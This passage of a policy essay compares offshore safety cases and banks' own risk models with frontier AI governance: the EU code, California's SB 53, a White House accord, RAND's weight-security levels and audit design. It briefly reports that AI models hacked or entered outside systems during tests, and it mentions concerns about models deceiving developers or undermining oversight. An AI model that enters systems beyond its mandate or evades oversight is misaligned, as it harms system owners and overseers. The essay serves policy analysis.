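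The new duty also required different inspectors. An inspector with a checklist can find out whether a safety device works during a few hours on a platform, but needs a good understanding of drilling to judge whether the operator has identified every significant hazard. Carrigan, Febrizio and Shapiro (2020), in *Regulating Agencies*, note that management-based rules work best when the regulator can evaluate a firm's plans. Inspectors with that expertise are hard to hire. The American pipeline regulator was short of about 25 staff a year between 2000 and 2016, mostly inspectors, and blamed better pay in the industry. A regulator of frontier AI would have to compete with even higher salaries.

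The National Academy of Sciences suggests judging whether a rule is working by collecting data on near misses and other warning signs, which are much more common than disasters. Their connection to disasters is too loose for them to serve as legal limits, but they can help a regulator notice a growing hazard. The American offshore regulator made its near-miss reporting system voluntary and confidential, presumably because firms that fear a penalty report fewer incidents.

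### Offshore safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. *Choices in Regulatory Program Design and Enforcement* (Carrigan and Harrington, 2015) reports that Britain began to require one for every offshore installation after the 1988 accident on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 workers. Unlike Massachusetts factories, which can ignore their own plans, a British offshore operator needs the regulator to accept its safety case, and it breaks the law if it then fails to do what it promised in the case.

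The operator describes the installation and its management system, identifies the hazards that could lead to a major accident, and explains how it controls them. It must show that it has reduced the risks to a level "as low as reasonably practicable". In British law this means taking a precaution unless the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Most cases run to several hundred pages. The operator must review its case thoroughly every five years or after a significant change.

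Britain kept many specific rules alongside the safety case. For example, official guidance calls for enclosed lifeboats with room for 150% of the people on board, unless the operator can justify a different standard. This exception is similar to the customized approach in PCI DSS.

Reviewing safety cases takes considerable expertise. The British regulator's offshore division had about 125 staff, including specialists in wells, diving and emergency planning, for roughly 320 installations. It reviewed around 100 cases a year and billed operators for the time. Its teams typically spend two or three days on an installation, compared with a few hours for an American inspection.

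In 2015 the division's inspections and investigations found more than 750 failures to comply, but it issued only 35 enforcement notices and resolved the rest in other ways. British officials describe their relationship with operators as cooperative, and the regulator has a legal duty to help operators improve their cases. Cooperation may encourage operators to disclose problems, but it can also make a regulator lenient, and the figures are consistent with either.

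Offshore workers were sceptical when these regimes began because they were used to clear requirements and worried that operators would write plans that workers could not evaluate. Operators must now consult workers' safety representatives on each case, but the public has no comparable access because the regulator doesn't publish the cases it accepts. Even the National Academy of Sciences' committee could not read one. The committee also did not set out to compare safety under the different regimes, so its study provides no evidence that safety cases have made disasters less likely.

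### The Nimrod safety case

A safety case can also fail completely. In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. The Nimrod Review, an independent inquiry led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, reported in 2009 that fuel had probably leaked onto a very hot pipe, a danger that had been part of the aircraft's design for decades.

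BAE Systems, the manufacturer, had completed a safety case for the Nimrod less than two years before the fire. The safety case missed this danger and left many other hazards unresolved. The Ministry of Defence accepted it anyway, and QinetiQ, the independent adviser, failed to check it properly. According to Haddon-Cave, the people involved assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown successfully for some 30 years, so preparing the safety case became a paperwork exercise.

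On paper, the arrangement had most of the features this kind of regulation depends on, with an expert author, an independent adviser and a customer who had to approve the result. But everyone assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe. The authors collected support for that conclusion when they should have looked for ways the aircraft could catch fire. An AI developer that has run a model for months without a serious incident could easily make the same mistake. A reviewer whose job is to find a fatal flaw in the argument would be a better safeguard than one who checks that the document is complete.

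### Banks that estimate their own risk

The Nimrod safety case may have reflected a sincere belief that the aircraft was safe, but banks have a financial reason to underestimate their risks. A bank must fund part of its lending with shareholders' money, called capital, which absorbs losses when borrowers fail to repay. Capital is expensive, so banks generally prefer to hold less of it. International rules introduced in the 2000s require more capital for riskier loans and let banks with approved models estimate the risk themselves.

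Under the standard formula, a bank that expects 1% of its company loans to default each year needs about €7.40 of capital for every €100 it lends, assuming that it loses 45% of a defaulted loan and that loans last two and a half years. If it expects 2% to default, it needs about €9.20. A bank whose true default rate is 2% can therefore reduce its required capital by about a fifth if it estimates 1%.

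In *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2022) used data on individual loans in Germany, where banks adopted the new approach at different times, to compare the banks' estimates with how often borrowers later defaulted. The 2016 version reports that the estimates were systematically 0.5 to 1 percentage points below the actual default rates. If a bank predicted that 1% of 10,000 loans would default, an error of that size would mean 150 to 200 defaults instead of 100.

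An earlier version of the study also found that loans made under the new approach had higher default and loss rates than other loans, even though the rules treated them as less risky.

Two findings are hard to explain as honest forecasting errors, even though the approach reached Germany in 2007, just before a financial crisis. Banks underreported risk more when they had more to gain from it. They also charged higher interest on loans made under the new approach, which suggests that they knew these loans were riskier than their official estimates implied. Supervisors had reviewed and approved the banks' models, but this did not prevent biased results. Behn and colleagues conclude that sophisticated rules can have undesired effects where strategic misbehaviour is hard to detect.

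The same incentive exists wherever a firm's own estimate determines how much it has to spend on safety. A company seeking an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate can avoid an expensive control by scoring a risk slightly lower. A frontier AI developer may have to delay a release if it judges that a model has crossed a threshold in its safety framework. An AI regulator would also find a biased estimate harder to expose than a bank regulator would. Thousands of loans default every year, so researchers can compare predictions with results, but nobody can do this for a catastrophe that has never happened.

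Bank regulators responded partly by limiting how far a low risk estimate can reduce a bank's capital requirement. In 2017 they agreed that the total requirement for a bank using its own models should eventually be at least 72.5% of what the standard method would give. An AI regulator could likewise require certain safeguards for every highly capable model, whatever risk the developer estimates, and use the estimate only to decide what the developer must add. It could also have independent testers repeat a sample of the developer's capability tests, as the technicians in Gujarat did with pollution readings.

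## The EU code, California's law and the White House accord

Three process-based instruments now apply to frontier AI developers. The European Union published a code of practice in July 2025, California passed a law that September, and six companies signed an accord at the White House on 29 September 2026. Under all three, each developer decides how much risk is too much, much as German banks estimated the risk of their own loans. The instruments differ mainly in how much a developer must show outsiders and in the consequences it faces if it breaks its commitments.

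### The EU code, from naming a risk to accepting it

The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) covers "systemic" risks, the AI Act's term for large-scale dangers specific to the most capable general-purpose models. Signing the code is optional, but a developer that doesn't sign has to show some other way of meeting its duties under the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission could not enforce these duties until 2 August 2026. Since then it has been able to demand information or access to a model, and to order a recall. The Act allows fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

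The code is most specific about its paperwork requirements, most of which an official can check by comparing dates. A developer must finish its safety framework at least two weeks before it puts a model on the market, and give the EU's AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days. It must review the framework at least every 12 months and log what it changed and why. It must also forecast when it will have a model more dangerous than any it has built.

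The code is less specific about the risk assessment itself. For example, a developer whose model is unusually good at biology must first name the model's risks. Four are compulsory for every signatory: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, loss of human control over the model, help with cyber attacks, and harmful manipulation of people. The developer must also look for other risks, such as those to public health or fundamental rights. For each risk it writes scenarios, such as a student with some laboratory training using the model to grow a dangerous virus, but it decides how many to write and in how much detail. The compulsory list prevents a developer from ignoring a whole category of danger, which ISO/IEC 42001 does not do. The developer can still miss the particular way a disaster could happen, as the Nimrod safety case did.

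Next, the developer analyses each risk. It must gather outside information, test the model, work out how the harm could unfold, estimate how likely and how severe it would be, and keep monitoring after release. The developer chooses the methods, although its tests must be at least state of the art, and it can express the estimate as a number or as a word such as "moderate". No one can test a prediction expressed only as "moderate". Researchers could expose the German banks' underestimates only because the banks had given numbers.

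Then the developer decides whether the risk is acceptable. It must define measurable tiers of risk based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model hasn't reached. It must also leave a safety margin and justify it, but the code doesn't set the margin's size. In the biology example, the developer might set a tier at the point where 30% of novices can complete a difficult laboratory task with the model's help, compared with 10% without it. In a trial, 22% succeed with the model's help. A safety margin of 10 percentage points lowers the threshold to 20%, so the developer has to treat the model as having reached the tier. A margin of 5 points lowers the threshold to 25%, and the model stays below it.

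If the developer finds the risk unacceptable, it may not go ahead. It must either add safeguards and assess the model again, or restrict or withdraw it. This is the strictest duty in the chapter, but the developer sets the threshold for unacceptable risk.

The main check on a developer that sets a lenient limit on acceptable risk is that it must defend the limit in writing. It sends the AI Office a report on each model, normally before release, with its results and its reasons for considering the risk acceptable. If one developer uses a 10-point margin and another a 5-point margin for the same danger, an official can ask why. The office has so few developers to supervise that it could plausibly make such comparisons every time.

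The code ties assessment to releases, whereas ISO certification involves yearly visits. The developer must do a full assessment before putting each new model on the market, although it can reuse earlier work that still applies. Between full assessments, it runs lighter, often automated tests at trigger points it chooses, such as a given amount of training or a wider release.

The term "state of the art" appears throughout the chapter and helps keep it current. When researchers invent a better test, signatories have to match it without anyone rewriting the code. But a handful of developers largely determine the state of the art, so if they all cut back their testing, the standard they have to meet could fall too.

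In a statement published alongside the chapter, the independent experts who led the drafting recommended reviewing the text regularly, such as every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases. They also wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 staff, and warned that nobody there had the job of following developments at the frontier. Britain's offshore regulator oversees hundreds of installations with not many more staff than that, so 100 would be ample to oversee a few AI developers if the office could find people able to challenge them.

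METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, published a sample framework in August 2025 that draws mainly on the code, with example wording and blanks for developers to fill in. METR (2025) cautions that the sample doesn't necessarily represent its view of an ideal framework. The sample should help smaller companies write their own, but some may copy it instead of designing a system for their own risks, as American offshore operators copied standard packages.

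### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, is shorter than the EU code and relies more on publication. The code requires developers to do certain things and report on them, while most of the California law requires them to describe their own approach and follow it. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) lists some of the subjects a framework has to cover, including how the developer uses national and international standards, sets thresholds for catastrophic risk and responds to serious incidents. The framework must also have a section on risks from the developer's internal use of its own models. The law sets no thresholds itself, and it has no equivalent of the EU rule against releasing a model whose risk the developer has judged unacceptable.

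The specific duties are again about documents and dates. Large developers must review their framework every year. De explains in *California Enacts SB 53* that they must post a report on their website before they offer a new model to outsiders. They must also send the state's emergency office summaries of their assessments of risks from internal use, by default every three months. They have 15 days to report a serious incident, or 24 hours if it puts people in imminent danger.

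The EU code and California's law define reportable incidents differently, so a developer whose model weights are stolen might have to report the theft under the EU code but not under California's law. The EU code gives developers five days to report a serious security breach, which includes the theft of weights. California's law counts such a theft as a reportable incident only if it results in death or injury.

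California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. For a developer above the law's $500 million revenue threshold, that is less than 0.2% of annual revenue. A fine that small is unlikely to change a decision about releasing a major model, although a public finding that a company broke its own safety promises might hurt the company more.

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of nine laws, bills and pledges, shows where other states go further than California. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois's law, SB 315, requires them to use an outside evaluator. An early version of New York's act had a similar requirement, which the legislature removed after fierce opposition. California added one to its bill in July 2025 but removed it before the final vote, so developers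 there need only disclose whether they use outside assessors.

Researchers won't be able to compare Illinois with California the way Bennear compared states with and without planning laws, because the same few companies sell the same models in both states. If an Illinois evaluation makes a model safer, Californians benefit too, so California can't serve as a comparison group.

### Trust but verify

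SB 53 follows an approach that its supporters call "trust but verify". The approach comes from the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which Governor Gavin Newsom commissioned after he vetoed a stricter bill in 2024. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report that Scott Singer led for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains the reasoning. Officials who act too early may entrench policies that don't work, but waiting may leave the public exposed to serious harm. The law is meant to avoid this dilemma by producing evidence. Because developers hold most of the technical knowledge, the state trusts them to design their own safeguards, but it requires them to disclose their reasoning and gives officials powers to check.

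This is close to Coglianese and Lazer's case for management-based regulation, with the addition that such a law could be worth having even if it prevented no harm in its first years, provided officials learned enough from it to write a better one. The California Legislature seems to have accepted that disclosure has limits, since *California SB 53* (2025) states in its findings that safety will depend partly on developers taking care in proportion to the foreseeable risks.

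Verification is the weak point. The state can check whether a developer kept its promises only if those promises were specific and the state can see what the developer did. Ziosi and the other contributors conclude that California needs more people and organisations able to evaluate models, and must ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. They leave open which companies the rules should cover, how officials should sort through incident reports, and how the state should respond if AI systems begin to automate AI research entirely. People who understand these systems well enough to check them are scarce, and developers want to hire them too. One contributor has since moved to Anthropic and another to the California office that receives the incident reports, while a member of the advisory group is now at OpenAI.

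The report also treats the level of detail in a safety framework as an open design choice. The law penalises a developer for breaking its own promises, which gives developers a reason to promise little. Suppose one developer's framework commits it to 100 hours of expert testing for biological risks before each release, and another's commits it to "appropriate" testing. If both do 60 hours, only the first has broken the law.

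This problem was central to a dispute in February 2026. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, without safeguards that OpenAI's framework required. OpenAI had rated the model "high" for cyber risk, and the group read the framework as requiring protection against such a model deceiving its developer or undermining oversight. OpenAI replied that it needed those safeguards only for models that could also act on their own over long periods. Clearer wording in the framework would have settled the matter before the release, and OpenAI acknowledged that the wording was ambiguous.

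Detailed plans also have drawbacks. A precise description of security measures could help a thief, and a developer that publishes its exact tests may later train models to pass them, even unintentionally. Detailed plans also need revising more often. But these are mostly arguments against publishing the details, and a developer can give officials a fuller version in confidence, as signatories of the EU code already do. For each threshold, that version should at least name the test, the result that counts as crossing the threshold and the safeguard that follows, so that officials can tell whether the developer did what it promised.

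### When a developer rewrites its own framework

A precise promise is worth less if the company can change it whenever it becomes inconvenient. Two revisions show what this can look like.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, stated that the company might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the risk had changed, announce the adjustment, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall danger of severe harm. The reasoning is that one company's restraint does little good if a rival has already released something equally dangerous. But every developer could use the same clause, so one careless release might loosen safeguards across the industry.

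OpenAI also removed persuasion from the risks the framework tracks and moved it to its ordinary usage rules. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, pointed out another change missing from OpenAI's published list. The new version no longer required tests of some fine-tuned models, meaning models trained further for a particular purpose.

Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026 with version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Under earlier versions, the company had committed not to train or release a model capable of catastrophic harm unless adequate safeguards were in place. The new version separated what Anthropic would do on its own from what it thought the whole industry should do, and it no longer included a firm commitment to stop unilaterally. The company also committed to publish regular risk reports and a roadmap of safety goals.

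Anthropic gave several reasons. Its tests often could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, and governments had been slower to act than it had hoped. There were also some strong safeguards that no single company could implement alone. RAND had judged that nobody could yet secure model weights against the most capable states, and that doing so would probably need government help. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that stopping the company's model training while its competitors carried on would not help anyone.

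Chris Painter of METR, who had reviewed a draft, welcomed the emphasis on transparency. But he worried that without fixed thresholds, danger could grow gradually with no single moment setting off an alarm. He also saw the change as a sign that methods for assessing and reducing risk were not keeping up with what models could do.

Anthropic's reasons are serious, and a promise that a company cannot keep is a weak safeguard. But the original commitment was useful because it would apply even when stopping put the company at a disadvantage, and Anthropic dropped it as competition increased that disadvantage. Any developer in the same position would face similar pressure, which is a good argument for putting the most important limits in a law that applies to all developers.

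Neither California's law nor the EU code prevents a developer from weakening its framework. In California, the developer must publish a materially changed version within 30 days and justify the change. Signatories of the code must log the change, and their framework must remain at least state of the art. These duties make any weakening visible, which would have addressed Adler's complaint about the unlisted change but not Painter's about fixed thresholds.

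### What the six companies signed

The White House accord has one page of text and one of signatures. The signatories are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that a company training and deploying frontier models should have:

- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks
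- an internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these and makes sure problems are fixed

The first layer also contains the accord's most specific promise, that companies should ensure their models do not hack or enter computer systems in unintended ways. This is an outcome requirement, and three of the signatories had recently disclosed that their models had done something similar during tests. The other layers are about process. Large banks have long organised oversight in a similar way, and the EU code also expects a developer to separate the people who are responsible for a risk from those who monitor it and those who audit the result.

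The accord names no penalty and creates no new legal duty. President Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vice President Vance also prefers working with the companies to regulating them. The text acknowledges that lawmakers may eventually want to turn the measures into law. The signatories disagree less about what the measures are than about whether they are enough. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as the companies accepting responsibility for safety.

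| | EU code | California's SB 53 | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Optional way to comply with a binding law | Binding | None |
| Outside assessment | Normally required for the four listed risks | Optional, but the developer must disclose its approach | Promised |
| Who receives the findings | The EU's AI Office | The public and a state office | The company's board |
| Largest fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million | $1 million per violation | None |

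There is still a reasonable case for the accord. It covers Meta, which refused to sign the EU code, and it commits all six companies to outside assessment, which California's legislature declined to require. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, which a future law could adopt. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued that the public needs confidence that the technology works as intended, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. A company that has made a public promise beside the president will also find it harder to tell its investors that audits are a waste of money.

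The fourth layer could matter most inside a company. Basu notes that on the day of the signing, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If that is right, the warnings stopped with managers who had reason to ignore them. A safety team that reports directly to independent directors can bypass those managers. But the directors answer to shareholders, and none of the four layers requires anyone to report an unfavourable finding to a public official who could act if the board did not.

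Voluntary programmes such as the EPA's Performance Track have a discouraging record, although outside audits may have helped ISO 14001 do better than Responsible Care. The accord also includes outside audits, so its value probably depends on who the auditors are and what they are allowed to examine. Trump plans a 10-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). If the board had access to the audit reports, it could supply some of the outside pressure that the accord lacks.

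### Who may audit an AI developer

The White House accord requires an independent auditor but doesn't define one, so each company can choose its own definition. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that it sets no qualifications for assessors, test of independence or rules on conflicts of interest. One developer could hire a skilled team with full access to its models, while another could pay a firm to review controls that the firm had helped design, and both would have kept their commitment. Desai runs a company that sells AI assessments and would benefit from formal requirements, but the criticism is correct. The payment-card rules already forbid assessors from testing customised controls that they helped build.

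"Auditor or evaluator" also covers two jobs. An evaluator tests the model, for example by trying to get it to explain how to make a nerve agent. An auditor examines the company, checking whether staff ran the planned tests and managers acted on the results. As Desai points out, the two jobs need different skills, and experience in one doesn't qualify anyone for the other. A developer that hired only an auditor could show that its procedures worked without learning whether its model was dangerous. If it hired only an evaluator, it would learn about one model at one moment, but little about how the company would handle its next model.

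The EU code is more specific about evaluators. They must have expertise in the relevant risk and experience testing models, and they must protect the developer's confidential information. Signatories must use them for the four compulsory risks unless the model is at least as safe as one that has already been assessed, or the developer searched early and could not find anyone qualified. The second exception is probably necessary while evaluators are scarce, but developers face no penalty if the supply of evaluators never grows. A regulator should at least ask to see whom the developer approached and on what terms.

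OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* proposes national rules that include outside audits and tests for severe risks. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a research organisation that marked up the proposal, responded that the duties it lists form a sequence, in which the most important ones depend on prerequisites that OpenAI did not state. For example, someone has to decide what counts as failing before an auditor can fail a developer. Otherwise the auditor can only report that the developer met its own criteria, which is roughly what an ISO certificate already shows.

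The question of how to pay auditors is also unresolved. Under the accord, the developer can choose and pay its own auditor, the arrangement that produced many false pollution readings in Gujarat. Desai suggests disclosure of commercial ties and independent review of the auditors' work. Disclosure alone seems too weak, since the Gujarat regulator knew who was paying. Six companies could instead pay into a common fund that assigns auditors without waiting for a law, though the auditors would still depend on the industry for work.

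The accounting profession has begun to offer a partial model. Desai describes a joint product from the AICPA, the American accountants' institute, and AIUC, a company that certifies AI agents. It combines a conventional review of a firm's controls with technical tests that assessors repeat every quarter. The fixed retesting schedule is worth copying, because payment-card firms often let their testing lapse.

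### Have developers changed what they do?

There is very little evidence so far that any of the three instruments has changed how developers test, secure or release their models. One reason is that lawmakers mostly wrote down what companies already did. CSIS finds that the bills that became law were modest and mirrored industry practice, while the most demanding bills failed. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, twenty companies pledged to publish safety frameworks, before California required them. If every large developer now has a framework, most of those frameworks can't be credited to the law.

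Companies have changed their safety paperwork. In December 2025, for example, Anthropic published a separate framework to comply with SB 53. A regulator can enforce such documents, but a new document is weak evidence of a safer model. The incident disclosures of 2026 could be better evidence if the reporting duties prompted them, though customers, journalists and the owners of the affected systems also gave the companies reasons to disclose the incidents.

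The best evidence that a process can alter a decision comes from a voluntary framework, before any of these instruments applied. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards, as its policy required, because it could not rule out that the model would help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. It did so even though the safeguards placed some burden on the company. About a week earlier, however, it had revised the policy to fit what it could do, so the security safeguards no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing the model's weights.

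The accord is too recent to judge, and the Commission has had its enforcement powers only since August 2026. Researchers looking for an effect should focus on duties that go beyond earlier practice, such as California's regular reports on internal use and the outside evaluations in Illinois. They could compare how long developers tested their models, and how often an outsider's finding led to a new safeguard, before and after each duty began. Stronger evidence would be a developer delaying a release because of an unfavourable assessment, especially if internal records showed that it had planned to go ahead.

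## Lists of required safeguards for AI

The EU code, California's law and the White House accord leave most decisions about safeguards to the developer, but several groups have tried to write lists of required controls. The most detailed lists are for preventing the theft of model weights, since thieves can use many of the same methods to steal weights as to steal card numbers. Newer proposals would give the US government the much harder task of setting safeguards for models that could help make weapons, attack computer systems or escape human control.

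### RAND's five security levels

RAND's 2024 study of securing model weights defines five security levels (SLs), each meant to stop a more capable kind of attacker than the last. The levels are cumulative, so a developer at SL3 also has the measures from SL1 and SL2.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack many targets at random | Multi-factor authentication, software updates, access logs |
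| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights only on servers, hardware security keys for staff, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and dishonest employees | Access to weights only through software that makes copying difficult |
| SL4 | Leading state hacking groups in their standard operations | Hardware that limits how fast data can leave |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone |

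RAND's experts scored how feasible each attack method was for each kind of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). RAND generally put each defence in the lowest security level whose attackers scored above 1 on the attack it prevents. Some exotic-sounding attacks are cheap. For instance, a $180 USB cable can give an attacker full remote control of a device, so it is reasonable that SL4 bans devices near the computers that store the weights.

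Strong protection against one kind of attack doesn't make up for weak protection against another. A developer with excellent encryption can still lose its model weights through a forgotten copy on a less secure machine. A list of required safeguards is useful because a security team that relies on its own ideas may overlook a whole category of attack.

Another reason, according to RAND, is that general security frameworks increasingly let organisations define their own requirements, and those organisations reach very different conclusions about what they need. That may be fine when a company risks only its own money, but the public would also suffer if someone stole a dangerous model. RAND also warns that a fixed list could distract a security team from its organisation's particular needs. It offers the levels as guidance for those teams, not as a complete standard, so a law that simply required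 "SL3" would need much more drafting.

### Lists for developers to follow

Under the EU code, a developer first chooses which attackers its security should stop. On RAND's scale of security levels, which runs from SL1 to SL5, stopping criminals and dishonest employees would require something like SL3, while stopping foreign intelligence agencies would require SL4 or SL5. The code's default is to encrypt stored weights and keep the keys on a security chip. That control alone is only part of a basic standard, since RAND puts encryption at SL1 and secure key management at SL2.

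The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is adapting a much longer list, its SP 800-53 catalogue of security controls for all kinds of organisation. An "overlay" selects and adjusts the controls that matter for a particular kind of system. NIST published a concept paper on overlays for AI in August 2025. In January 2026, it was still asking which controls to add to the first overlay, for predictive AI systems, which forecast or classify (NIST, 2026). An overlay for AI developers would link the catalogue to existing guidance on secure software development and misuse, but NIST describes this work as "resources pending". Organisations can choose whether to use the overlays and how much of them to adopt.

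The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, recommends encrypting model weights, requiring two or more administrators to cooperate on critical tasks, and using lists such as the CIS Controls as a baseline. It cautions that these recommendations may not suit every firm.

The most demanding list comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that works with security staff from frontier developers. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) adapts NIST's catalogue to defend against an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. The weights would be kept in "enclaves", each inside a single building on a network with no outside connection. Only software the developer had tested and signed could run there. Data travelling between sites would pass through two encryption devices from different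 suppliers, in case one had a hidden flaw.

This first draft concentrates on measures that take years to prepare, such as secure buildings and specialised chips, because the task force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. It also shows the limits of prescribing specific controls. Thiergart and colleagues don't know whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help. They also judge that existing defences can't reliably detect malicious material that a sophisticated attacker has planted in training data, so their standard requires developers to isolate and screen incoming data and to invest in research on detection.

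### How far developers have got

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the policies of twelve developers and lists model weight security as a common element. But these policies state what companies intend to do, and developers reveal little about which security level they have reached. *Security*, an undated talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that weights were sometimes still on researchers' laptops, which falls short of SL2. The speaker expected developers to move them into data centres. Brundage et al. (2026) found that outsiders lack reliable ways to judge whether leading developers' safety and security claims are accurate.

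Ordinary security weaknesses apparently still matter at a leading developer. In April 2026 an unauthorised group reportedly reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview model through access Anthropic had given a contractor, according to the newsletter article *Closing the AI Security Gap*. In March a misconfigured website system had revealed information about the model before Anthropic intended. The article describes the group using the model but doesn't allege that anyone copied the weights. SL2 includes checks on suppliers' security and on configuration errors, so neither failure required an attacker with a state's resources.

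### Which measures have evidence behind them

The controls with good evidence from real losses are mostly at the bottom of RAND's scale. The studies of insurance claims and user accounts support multi-factor authentication, prompt software updates and monitoring software on staff computers, which all begin at SL1. A rule-maker choosing controls to stop intelligence agencies has to rely on the judgement of experts, who disagree with each other.

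RAND found that experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed deeply about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. Some wanted to cut the number of people with access to the weights to the low tens, which others considered unnecessary or unworkable. The experts agreed more about which measures belonged on the list than about which mattered most. This makes the list hard to turn into law, because each measure burdens developers and nobody knows which ones they could safely leave out.

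Some controls have a clear physical rationale even without data on losses. If a model's weights take up two terabytes and the hardware lets only one megabyte leave per second, a thief who controlled every computer inside would need 23 days to send the weights out, which gives the developer time to notice. A small research team might never notice such a limit, but it could cripple a chatbot with millions of users. RAND's experts argued heatedly about this measure too. Some thought it would hardly affect legitimate use, while others thought it would be both ineffective and very disruptive.

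A trial could settle part of that argument. *After Mythos*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, proposes that US agencies and companies run a small secure service for using AI models, to find out whether advanced security measures are feasible and what they cost. Such a pilot would provide good evidence on cost, but less on how well the measures stop theft by a foreign state.

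### Safeguards by level of danger

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a short policy outline from November, would set safeguards according to how dangerous a model is. This approach is based on those used for nuclear sites and biological laboratories. The US Department of Energy sorts nuclear facilities into hazard categories, mainly by how much radioactive material they hold and how far the harm from a release could spread. Biosafety levels run from 1, for microbes that rarely make healthy adults ill, to 4, for viruses such as Ebola, and each level has its own equipment and procedures.

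NIST, the national laboratories and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would write a similar scale for AI. It would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyber attacks and loss of control, and the agencies would test it against real incidents. Federal examiners with full access to models and facilities would work inside the companies to check that each model's safeguards matched its level. Companies supplying AI for high-risk military work would also have to disclose known risks, and could face penalties for knowingly concealing serious ones.

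The outline contains no levels or safeguards, and it gives the agencies six months to publish them. That deadline looks optimistic, because NIST took about five months to go from its concept paper to an annotated outline of one overlay, and that overlay covers the security of predictive AI, a much easier subject than loss of control.

A rough ranking of dangers is easier to produce than a list of required safeguards. *An Early Warning of Emerging Biosecurity Risks in Frontier LLMs* (2026) reports that China's cyber security standards committee, TC260, has a five-tier classification that puts AI applications for designing pathogens in the "major" and "especially major" tiers. The newest version of the committee's framework, *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), has an appendix of grading principles. In Britain, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for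 growth* (2026) lists the lack of defined harms and acceptable risks first among the gaps in AI regulation.

### A federal minimum

In August 2026 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed minimum federal standards in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*. The standards would cover developers that have begun training a model with at least 10²⁶ calculations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Each developer would publish a safety framework on five kinds of risk, including weapons, cyber attacks and the automation of AI research. The framework would have to state how the developer tests for each risk, which results trigger a response and when it notifies the government.

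Up to this point, ARI's proposal resembles California's law, but a federal regulator would decide what counts as adequate. The developer would still write its own framework, so the proposal is a process-based standard with a government minimum. How prescriptive it is would depend on how specific the regulator chose to be.

Under ARI's plan, the minimum could rise at each review but never fall. This could preserve a useless control, as PCI DSS did for years by requiring password changes every 90 days. ARI tries to avoid this by letting technical requirements relax when safety methods improve, provided the public keeps the same margin of safety. The regulator would then have to compare the safety margins of two different safeguards, which may not be possible yet.

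ARI's arrangements for checking developers are more convincing. Government examiners would judge both whether a developer follows its framework and whether the framework is good enough. Approved private firms could later take over some of the compliance checks, but only government examiners would ever judge the frameworks themselves. Developers would pay these firms through a fund run by the regulator. In the final phase, each developer would choose one firm for each kind of risk and the government would assign another, and a marked difference between their findings would prompt a review. These arrangements include much of what reduced false reports in the Gujarat experiment.

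The draft *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026), proposed by two members of the House of Representatives, would have the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation write guidelines and voluntary standards. Licensed private verifiers would audit developers and assess whether their safeguards are adequate. In practice, these verifiers could end up deciding many of the details.

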